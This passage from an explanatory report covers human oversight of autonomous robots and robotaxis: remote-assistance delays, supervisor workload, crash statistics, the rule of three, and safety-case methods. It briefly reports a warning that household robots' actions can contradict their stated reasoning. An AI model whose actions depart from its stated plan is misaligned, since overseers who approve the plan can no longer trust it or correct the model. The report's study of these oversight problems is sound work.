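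According to Tesla's reply, its operators can, as a last resort, take control of a car moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h) and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo had a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road, but as of February 2026 had never used it outside training. In November Waymo temporarily restricted all of its freeway service, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

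Waymo's *Advice, not control* stresses that its agents don't continuously monitor the cars. This avoids much of the vigilance problem, because an agent who handles one request after another has something to do. But it also means nobody is on the loop, and a car that has misjudged a scene without detecting a problem won't send a request. When Kit Kat crawled under the taxi in San Francisco, presumably no agent was watching, so none could have remembered that he was there.

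Remote workers therefore often get involved after harm has occurred. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. People at the scene may also need help with a car that is in their way. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that, after robotaxis blocked first responders, Texas will require emergency response plans.

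### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote worker who receives a request can still answer it wrongly. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that doesn't yet give a cause. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, so the mistake wasn't unique to remote work.

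In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither seems the most likely explanation. The agent worked in Michigan, and the workers without US licences are Waymo's overseas staff. A delay of a fraction of a second shouldn't matter much when the bus is standing still.

Bainbridge noted that plant operators often came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift because they needed that long to get a feel for what the process was doing. A remote agent joins a scene without that preparation and usually leaves within seconds. Bainbridge also observed that people who monitor automation often rely on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors won't have. Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators as remote specialists, and may find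 them harder to replace than it expects.

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there. In Austin, however, the agent gave incorrect information that the car had requested because its own system couldn't determine the answer reliably. Limiting a supervisor's orders, as the Machinery Regulation does, wouldn't prevent this kind of error. A better safeguard would be to let any one person make a robot more cautious, but require a second opinion before an answer cancels a precaution. This would cause some delay, which is acceptable for a car that has already stopped.

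Household robots may be even harder to supervise because, as Sinha and colleagues warn, their actions can contradict their stated reasoning. If a resident approves the plan "put the cleaner away", the robot's arm may still do something else.

### How far a robot travels while it waits

The third premise, that the supervisor has an effective action available, often fails because of speed. A remote supervisor lengthens the delay *t* before braking begins, and the robot covers a distance of *vt* in that time. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US agents and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. If an agent abroad had to stop a car, sending the picture out and the command back would take about half a second, without any time to think. The other delays in the table, 3 and 10 seconds, are illustrative values for a fast and a slow human response:

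| Robot | Speed | 0.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current feed pusher | 0.2 m/s | 0.1 m | 0.6 m | 2 m |
| Household robot | 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 3 m | 10 m |
| Faster feed pusher | 1.2 m/s | 0.6 m | 3.6 m | 12 m |
| Taxi in town | 50 km/h | 7 m | 42 m | 139 m |
| Taxi on a freeway | 100 km/h | 14 m | 83 m | 278 m |

The braking distance adds to this. A remote stop might well save a cow that is slowly being squeezed against a fence, but can't prevent a taxi from hitting a child who runs out 20 metres in front of it. Waymo acknowledges that requests to its agents aren't designed for avoiding collisions in real time.

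Bainbridge similarly concluded that industrial plants need a reliable automatic response to any failure that develops within seconds, and that nobody should build a plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The same test seems right for robots, and hiring more supervisors can't replace a reliable automatic response.

Delay matters most when a person drives the vehicle directly. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no research or federal standard sets a comparable limit for remote advice. The companies reported average one-way delays from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Tesla didn't give a figure. Its 10 mph cap helps, but a car at that speed still travels 2.2 metres in half a second.

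### How many robots can one person serve?

A supervisor who is busy with one robot isn't free to help another. Suppose each robot works alone for a time *R* between requests, and each request takes the supervisor a time *H*. Each robot then occupies the supervisor for *H* out of every *R + H*, so one person can serve at most

*N = (R + H)/H = 1 + R/H*

robots. If household robots work for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes two minutes, the limit is 11 robots.

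This limit assumes that each request arrives just as the supervisor finishes the previous one. In practice some robots ask at the same time and others leave the supervisor idle. The standard queueing model for this situation assumes that the robots ask independently and that both times vary randomly around their averages. It gives these results for the same example:

| Robots per person | Chance that the supervisor is already busy | Average wait before help begins |
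|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11 seconds |
| 4 | 27% | 38 seconds |
| 6 | 44% | 77 seconds |
| 11 | 79% | over 4 minutes |

To respond immediately to at least seven requests in ten, a company could therefore assign each person only four robots, not 11. A four-minute wait may be fine once a robot has put the soup down, but not while it is still holding it.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty and more than 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. By the formula, agents can keep up only if the average time between a vehicle's requests is at least 42 times the length of a request, or 21 minutes if each request takes 30 seconds. The real requirement is lower because not all the cars are on the road at once. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026,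 Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

Waymo's figures also give an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly paid trips, that is an average of at most one minute and 46 seconds per trip, so the agents can't be doing most of the driving. The actual amount is unknown, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote workers intervene.

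The queueing model's weakest assumption is that requests for help arrive independently. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, which in some cases delayed responses and added to the congestion.

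Some of the stranded robotaxis were also blocking each other. According to an article from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, somebody may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. Staffing for an average day is not enough. Zoox told Markey that it can reduce the number of robotaxis available if its remote workers become too busy, which is a sensible precaution.

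Pressure at work can also limit a supervisor's freedom. Waymo assesses its agents on correctness and handling time, and immediately suspends their certification after a mistake until they have retrained. These practices are understandable in a busy service, but they may make an agent hesitate to take another minute to look at a confusing scene. Nobody has established whether this played any part in Austin.

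### Remote workers in the home

Household robots move slowly enough for a remote worker to be useful, and makers have begun to offer this help. When the robot maker 1X began taking orders for its home humanoid, Neo, in October 2025, it offered to have its staff remotely guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned.

Human oversight puts privacy at risk. Sinha and colleagues note that home robots have continuous access to intimate spaces, and mention a robot vacuum cleaner that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020. An attacker could also steer a robot to film people in private or to target children.

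Better supervision tends to reduce privacy, because a supervisor needs to see the robot's surroundings. A complete view is a reasonable demand in a warehouse, but in a home it includes the bathroom door, the medicine on the table and anyone asleep on the sofa. A manufacturer could blur people's faces, but then a remote supervisor couldn't see that a toddler had a pill in her mouth.

Among robotaxi companies, Waymo bans personal devices from the rooms where its agents work, and Zoox gives its remote workers no access to riders' personal information. These rules are useful, but a home robot needs more. It could ask a resident for permission before each connection, show a light while somebody is watching, and keep its cameras off in certain rooms. Guests and children would still not have agreed to the connection, which is a good reason to keep it short and to have the robot reach a safe state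 first.

### Who notices a distressed cow?

A farmhand who pushes feed by hand walks past every cow at the fence and may notice that one is limping or hasn't eaten. The Juno robot makes the same trip without checking on the cows. Bainbridge observed that plant operators notice odd behaviour in the things they look at as part of their task but may miss changes elsewhere. A person who no longer does the feeding will probably notice less about how the cows eat.

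The Machinery Regulation doesn't clearly fill this gap. The information the supervisor receives concerns the machine's operation, movement and positioning. If the robot has trapped a cow against the fence, that is arguably a dangerous situation that calls for an alert, provided the robot can detect it. A cow in pain at the other end of the barn probably wouldn't trigger an alert, because her pain has nothing to do with the machine.

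Additional sensors could help, but only with signs of distress that somebody has thought to program them to detect. A remote worker responsible for fifty barns could also look at pictures of the herd, but might never have learned to tell a sick cow from a resting one. The simplest remedy is to make observing the animals part of somebody's job again, with a daily walk through the herd and a named person who answers alerts at night.

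If a dog panics whenever a household robot moves and the owners are at work, the first person to notice may be a remote worker who has connected to the robot to deal with a broken plate. That worker should have the authority to stop the robot for the dog's sake and tell the owners.

### Blame and responsibility

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

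When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the system and its maker. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's description fits the Tempe crash only in part, because the operator had enough time to act and chose to watch a video. But that doesn't excuse Uber's managers, who had decided to disable one braking system, delay another and remove the second operator. Those decisions made a pedestrian's life depend on the kind of attention that people are known to be bad at sustaining. The agent in the school bus case fits the description better, if a single hurried "No" was enough to set the car moving. Retraining that agent would not prevent other agents from making the same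 mistake.

There is little reason to stop holding individuals responsible. Bainbridge expected the public to reject high-risk systems with no human component, and many of the Australians who discussed automated farms insisted that somebody be accountable for the animals. People also deal with situations that no designer foresaw. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper, argues that the variability of human performance is an indispensable asset and that few of the usual safety measures would work without it.

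Responsibility should go to people for whom the four premises hold. A remote agent with a few seconds and one camera view seldom qualifies, but a manager who decides how many robots each person supervises has time, information and authority. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, which an agent answering questions one car at a time could not have done.

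## What accident records show

Accident records reflect how well all of a robot's protections work together, including its supervisors. But they are evidence that a robot is safe enough only if they meet several conditions. Suppose a manufacturer advertises a feed pusher with "ten years without an accident". Someone must have counted the harms, using a definition that includes a farmhand's broken toe, and measured the exposure, because ten years with one machine provide less evidence than three months with a hundred. The record also needs a fair comparison, such as a farmer who pushes feed by tractor in a similar barn, and people who don't work for the manufacturer should be able to check the figures. Records for driverless taxis come closest to meeting these conditions, while those for factory robots go back furthest.

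### Deaths and injuries in factories

On 25 January 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan had a fault, so Robert Williams, 25, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle, which was still running, crushed him from behind. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) reports that half an hour passed before anyone found his body.

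In 1984 another American worker crossed a safety rail to clear up scrap metal, and the back of a robot crushed him against a fixed pole. The US public health agency, CDC (1985), called this the first documented robot-related death in the country, evidently unaware of Williams's death in 1979.

In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a national register of work deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", read the descriptions and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim. At least 24 people died during maintenance. Where the register described the maintenance, most of the victims were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

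Most of these robots were fixed in place, but people who free a stuck feed pusher or humanoid face a similar danger. Layne mentions a driverless forklift that started again and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it.

The total depends on the search method. Government researchers had earlier counted 61 deaths over a shorter period, 1992 to 2015, according to the trade magazine ISHN. Layne thinks 41 is probably too low, because some descriptions were brief and the search left out words such as "manipulator". Deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of about five years, while robots became much more common. The risk per robot has therefore probably fallen, but the register doesn't record how many hours people spent near robots.

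Injuries are far more common than deaths. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims. Of these, 85% involved no more than medical care and a week off work. About a fifth came from overexertion and similar strains, such as those from lifting robot parts. Claims fell by 51% over the two decades.

The researchers classified three quarters of the claims as involving robotic arms in collaborative applications. Nobody knows how many hours people worked beside collaborative and fenced arms, so this share doesn't show that collaborative arms are more dangerous. Arms designed for contact with people were rare before about 2010, so the category probably includes many ordinary arms that workers approached.

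*Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, a 2024 study, identified 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly cut off fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. A mobile robot that can detect a standing adult but not an outstretched foot could therefore still cause a common kind of injury.

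Nearly all of this evidence comes from factories. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers 369 accidents in South Korea, more than 95% of them in manufacturing. Farms are much harder to assess. Hayden and colleagues note that US figures for nonfatal injuries leave out farms with fewer than 11 workers. An injury caused by a feed pusher on a small family farm may therefore not appear in any national figure. Of the 80 papers Hayden and colleagues reviewed, only 17 dealt even indirectly with workers' safety, health or well-being.

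### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Driverless taxis have better records because the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required their operators to report crashes since 2021. Waymo also publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

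| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Rear-end crash with an injury | 169 | 88 | −48% |

(The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages.)

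The difference is too large to be due to chance, even with only three serious crashes. The 95% confidence interval for that count extends only to about nine, far below 58.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% that drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

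The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury result is close to Waymo's own figure.

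The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The whole analysis is based on 64 driverless crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to police.

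IIHS's analysis was independent, but it relied on Waymo's mileage data and on crash reports written by the operators. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The results are good evidence about Waymo in the places where it drives, but they show very little about its competitors.

### Is the comparison fair?

The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) criticises companies for comparing themselves with this average instead of with matched vehicles or comparable drivers. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

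Insurance data counter part of this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, though drivers' sobriety might explain more. The average human driver is the right benchmark for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis reduce injuries on its streets, but not for a sober, careful parent deciding whether to drive or take one.

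Robotaxis also often drive empty, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of the driverless crashes reported by all US operators involved an empty car. In the sample Jang compared with crashes of human-driven cars, 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, against 66% of human-driven ones. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

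Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This shows that empty seats can't explain most of the reduction in crashes. But a passenger's own risk may not be 82% lower, because that average includes trips with no passenger to hurt.

Jang's analysis also helps explain why rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers were equal. Jang cautions that the ratio would make driverless cars look safer than they are if their abrupt braking caused other drivers to hit them, although the data didn't show this pattern.

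Another weakness of the crash reports is that the operators write the descriptions. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that it was the driverless car, but the model identified it as such in only seven. Some descriptions also omitted an airbag deployment or police involvement that the operator had recorded elsewhere on the form. These omissions may not be deliberate, but they matter to anyone who relies on the descriptions.

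### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but it hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, as programmed. It dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, before it stopped.

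The taxi should have stayed where it was because a person was underneath it. After a scrape, pulling over would have made sense, since a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. Even if no driver could have avoided the first impact, the dragging was a separate harm that the taxi caused by itself. Safety tests should continue until rescuers have reached the injured person and somebody has made the car safe to move, because tests that end at the collision would miss this kind of failure.

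Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Investigators had video, but a researcher with only the first report would have missed the most important fact about the crash.

Crash counts also can't show how far a robot was responsible. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). In both cities a human driver hit the pedestrian first and the crash involved a driverless taxi, so only an investigation of what each taxi did next can distinguish the two crashes.

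### The rule of three

A robot that has never killed anyone may simply not have operated for long enough. Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate *λ* per mile. The probability of no deaths in *n* miles is then

*P(0) = exp(−λn)*

The 95% upper bound on the event rate is the rate *λ* at which the probability of no events in *n* units of exposure is 5%. Solving *exp(−λn) = 0.05* gives *λ = 2.996/n*, or about *3/n*, which is known as the rule of three.

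In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its operator needs

*n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles*

without a death. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate of fatal crashes with human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.4, the requirement would fall to 214 million miles. If one person died, whoever was at fault, the requirement at 1.09 would rise to about 435 million.

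Even with no deaths, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would therefore be roughly the minimum needed to draw conclusions about its death rate. The company says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. A national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, because it includes rural roads and freeways. Serious injuries are a more useful measure for now because they are more common.

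The same rule shows that a small humanoid fleet provides little evidence of safety. Suppose that none of the 65,000 hours that Agility reports for its earlier humanoids led to a serious injury. The upper bound on the injury rate is then 3 in 65,000 hours, so a fleet of 100 robots working 2,000 hours each a year could seriously injure up to about nine people annually. This bound is too low, because *n* should count only the hours when someone was within reach, and those humanoids worked behind barriers.

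American workers had about 2.9 nonfatal injuries per 100 full-time jobs in 2020, according to Hayden and colleagues. To show that each robot injures people less often than that, a fleet of 100 humanoids would need about 103 robot-years without an injury, or roughly one calendar year. The rate of deaths at work in private industry was 3.4 per 100,000 full-time jobs, and showing that the robots kill less often than that would take about 88,000 robot-years without a death, or 880 calendar years. The real target should be stricter, because a robot that added as much risk as all other hazards at work combined would hardly be acceptable.

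### What a software update does to the record

These calculations assume that the robot stays the same. A new version of its software may remove an old fault, add a new one, or do both, and miles driven with the old version can't show which of these happened.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few per version for reliable comparisons. The combined record is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the service has prevented so far, but it is weaker evidence about any new version. Under the rule of three, a new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious injury for its own record to show that it beats the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could reach this total within weeks. Comparing death rates would take far longer, and Waymo might well have updated the software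 again by then.

The problem is worse for a small fleet if its software changes often. If the owner of those 100 humanoids installs a new model every month, each version runs for only about 17,000 hours in total. A month without a serious injury would still be compatible with a rate of 36 serious injuries a year.

The crash record from before a software update is still of some use. Nearly all of the earlier miles remain relevant if the update changes only the map display, but few do if it replaces the model that detects pedestrians, at least for pedestrian crashes. An engineer could count each old mile as a fraction of a new one. At one tenth, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would count as about 27 million. The engineer would have to choose the fraction by judging how much the update had changed, since it can't be calculated from the crash record.

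An accident record is also weaker evidence when the operating domain changes, and a good average can hide a specific fault. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 after several of its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Millions of safe miles on ordinary streets are weak evidence that a car can recognise a closed road.

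### Humanoids, household robots and animals

Records of injuries from humanoids come mostly from news reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has a monitor that automatically summarises these reports. *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026) describes a humanoid that collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu. *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (OECD, 2026) describes another humanoid, capable of martial arts moves, that injured a child's face and knocked out teeth. The AI Incident Database lists an incident in Xinjiang in which a humanoid reportedly kicked a boy in the abdomen during a show without clear barriers.

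It can be hard to tell whether autonomy played a part in these accidents. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a robot that was copying a person's movements when it kicked an engineer, so it may have been copying that person's kick. The monitor also includes allegations, such as a former engineer's claim that robots from the American company Figure AI could fracture a skull. The claim is a reason to measure the robots' force, but it is not a record of an accident.

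These cases show that humanoids can hurt bystanders, so keeping spectators out of reach would be a sensible rule for shows. The cases can't be used to estimate how often injuries happen, because nobody has counted the hours humanoids spend near people. Journalists are also more likely to hear about a filmed kick than about a bruise in a warehouse.

Accidents involving household robots are even harder to track. If a robot spills hot soup on a toddler, the hospital may record a scald without mentioning the robot. Layne found a similar problem in workplace data, where the standard injury codes had no separate category for robots. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering adding one when Layne's study came out in 2023.

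Harm to animals is mostly recorded when an owner or witness complains. *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, published by eWeek, reports that a passenger said on Reddit that a Waymo had run over a dog, and that the company confirmed its car had hit a small, unleashed dog. Waymo's main safety figures count injured people and deployed airbags, so they leave out a crash that kills a dog but injures no one and deploys no airbags. Without counts of crashes that kill animals for both robotaxis and human drivers, nobody can tell which kill more animals per mile.

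Wild animals are even less likely to appear in any record, but experiments can fill some of the gap. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021), Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 robotic lawnmowers on dead hedgehogs. Every mower had to touch a hedgehog before detecting it, and none detected the smallest young ones. Some models caused severe damage and others caused none. The tests show that mowers can injure hedgehogs and that manufacturers can reduce the danger, but they don't measure how many hedgehogs mowers kill in gardens.

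If only a fraction *r* of injuries is reported, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the injury rate of *3/(rn)* instead of *3/n* after *n* hours without a reported injury. For example, if farmers reported one in ten injuries from feed pushers, 100,000 hours without a report would give the same bound as 10,000 hours with complete reporting. If nobody collects reports, *r* is zero and the record gives no upper bound, however many machines are in use.

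A slow feed pusher may have an empty accident record because it hurts almost nobody, and its low speed is some evidence for this. But a manufacturer that cites a clean record as evidence of safety has to show that it would have heard about any injuries. It could start by logging operating hours and bumper hits, and by regularly asking farmers and vets about injuries to workers and cows.

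## Safety cases and legal approval

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence into one argument that a robot is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It needs several kinds because each is incomplete. Even a good accident record doesn't cover a barn where the robot has never worked, or software that its maker installed last week. A proof about a monitor and a test certificate for a bumper cover only those components.

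Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The idea is that operators know their own installations best, so they should have to explain why their installations are safe, not merely follow rules written for other installations. This approach suits robots, which often reach the market before anyone has written detailed rules for them.

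### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that can turn out to be false, such as "the robot stops before it injures anybody in the feed alley". Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, including test results, calculations and inspection records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Manufacturers can easily submit many test reports without this argument.

Suppose a feed pusher has a bumper and a camera, and a learned model uses the camera images to detect people and animals. Its maker wants to claim that the robot is acceptably safe for workers, visitors and cattle while it pushes feed in one particular barn. "Acceptably" needs a criterion. The maker might choose that the robot seriously injures people and cattle less often than the tractor it replaces, and that no reasonably practicable precaution is missing. A short safety case could then rest on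 five claims (all the evidence is invented):

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot stays on its route | 1,000 rounds without leaving it |
| It stops for anyone standing in its way without injuring them | 200 bumper tests, with force measurements |
| It detects people and animals lying in its way and stops before touching them | 400 camera trials with dummies and resting cows |
| If a component fails, it stops and stays where it is | A technician disconnected each component in turn |
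| Workers switch it off before they free or clean it | Training records and a month of observation |

The argument is that the robot can seriously injure somebody only if at least one of these claims is false. But the list of claims may be incomplete. If the engineers never considered that a frightened cow might knock over a farmhand while backing away from the robot, the farmhand could break a hip even if all five claims are true. The case therefore also needs a hazard analysis to show that the list is reasonably complete.

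### A calf in the shadow

The third claim rests on 400 camera trials, but the testers ran them by day, in good light and with adult cows. Even if every result is correct, the claim could still be false, because the trials did not cover cases such as a calf that squeezes through the feed fence at four in the morning and lies down in the shadow behind a heap of feed just before the robot arrives.

Safety engineers call a specific doubt of this kind a defeater. It is more useful than a general worry that cameras are unreliable, because it shows which claim could fail and under what conditions.

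The obvious option is more testing. Testers could place calf-sized dummies in the darkest parts of the alley at night, some of them half hidden by feed. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the robot misses fewer than 1% of calves in scenes like these. If calves got into the alley 20 times a year, the robot could still miss up to one every five years on average, which might not meet the maker's criterion.

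The maker could also add a laser scanner, which supplies its own light. Darkness would then matter much less, but the heap of feed could still hide the calf from the scanner.

The maker could instead approve the robot only for lit barns, which may be cheaper. This narrows the operating domain, and the top claim changes to match. The restriction is a weak precaution if it depends on the farmer remembering to leave the lights on. A light sensor that keeps the robot from driving in the dark is better, but it becomes a safety function and needs its own evidence.

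The farmer could also keep calves in another building. This removes most of the hazard, including the danger to calves behind heaps of feed in daylight, so it seems the best place to start. But cows sometimes give birth early, and the newborn may be in the area where the robot works. A sensible safety case would probably combine separate housing with the light sensor and some night trials, and state that a newborn calf hidden by feed remains a risk.

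Reviewers can make rough use of numbers to decide where to work next. If *d₁* to *d₅* are their doubts about the five claims, expressed as probabilities, then

*P(at least one claim is false) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅*

If each of the five claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 25%. If the evidence from the calf raises the doubt about the third claim to 40%, that limit rises to 60%. Perfecting the evidence for any other claim would then lower the limit by only five points, so another thousand laps of the barn would help little. These percentages are subjective estimates. A 60% chance that some claim is false also does not mean a 60% chance that somebody gets hurt, because a robot that cannot detect dark calves might work for years without encountering one.

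### AMLAS, SACE and UL 4600

In the barn example, the doubt about the calf concerns a learned model. In 2021 researchers at the University of York published a method for such models called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, each of which produces part of a safety argument. For the calf they would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers define what the robot needs from the model, which here is to detect anything alive in the alley early enough to stop.
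2. They turn this into requirements for the model, such as detecting a lying animal at least 60 centimetres long from three metres away, at the barn's lowest light level.
3. They collect data and justify that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A collection without calves at night would fail here.
4. They train the model and explain their choices.
5. They verify it on data that they kept out of the training.
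6. They install it in the robot and check that it still works with the real camera, dust on the lens included.

Engineers have to know already that calves matter, or find it out in the hazard analysis for the whole robot, because the method doesn't identify this.

York's companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), covers the whole robot. A model that detects every calf is of little use if the brakes are too weak or the signal arrives late. Lloyd's Register Foundation, which funded the work, describes SACE in *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* as the first methodology with a detailed process for creating a safety case for autonomous systems. Its eight stages cover, in order, the operating context, hazardous scenarios, a concept of safe operation, requirements, design, failures, situations outside the intended context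 and final verification.

Engineers using SACE still have to come up with the scenarios. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), also at York, note in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that the method encourages simulation but gives little guidance on how to do it. They built a tool that looks for edge cases, which are rare situations on the boundary of the operating domain. A language model running on a laptop writes a test scene from the robot's requirements and descriptions of the robot and its surroundings. A separate model criticises the scene, and a simulator runs the improved version. Depending on the result, the tool then tries either a variation on the scene or a quite different one. Afterwards it groups the results to find the conditions that trigger failures.

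The researchers report that this method finds more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods. It is particularly suited to finding dangerous combinations, because an obstacle may cause trouble only when others stand in certain places. For example, a calf behind a heap of feed might be a hazard even if a calf in the open and the heap alone are harmless. Because the results come from simulation, an engineer should treat a failure as a reason to test in a real barn and a pass as fairly weak evidence of safety.

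UL 4600 is a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, mainly for self-driving cars. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led much of the writing. The standard requires a safety case for products that operate without human supervision, but doesn't specify a number of test miles or a braking distance. It provides long lists of topics that the case must address, and makers must justify leaving out any they think don't apply. An independent assessor must assess the case.

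UL 4600 also requires makers to keep checking their assumptions once the product is in use. The maker of the feed pusher could count how often the bumper touches something that the camera should have detected first. Each such contact suggests, before any calf gets hurt, that the third claim is weaker than it looked. This requirement is probably the most valuable part of the standard for robots whose software changes every month.

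### What people have tried on fruit farms and elsewhere

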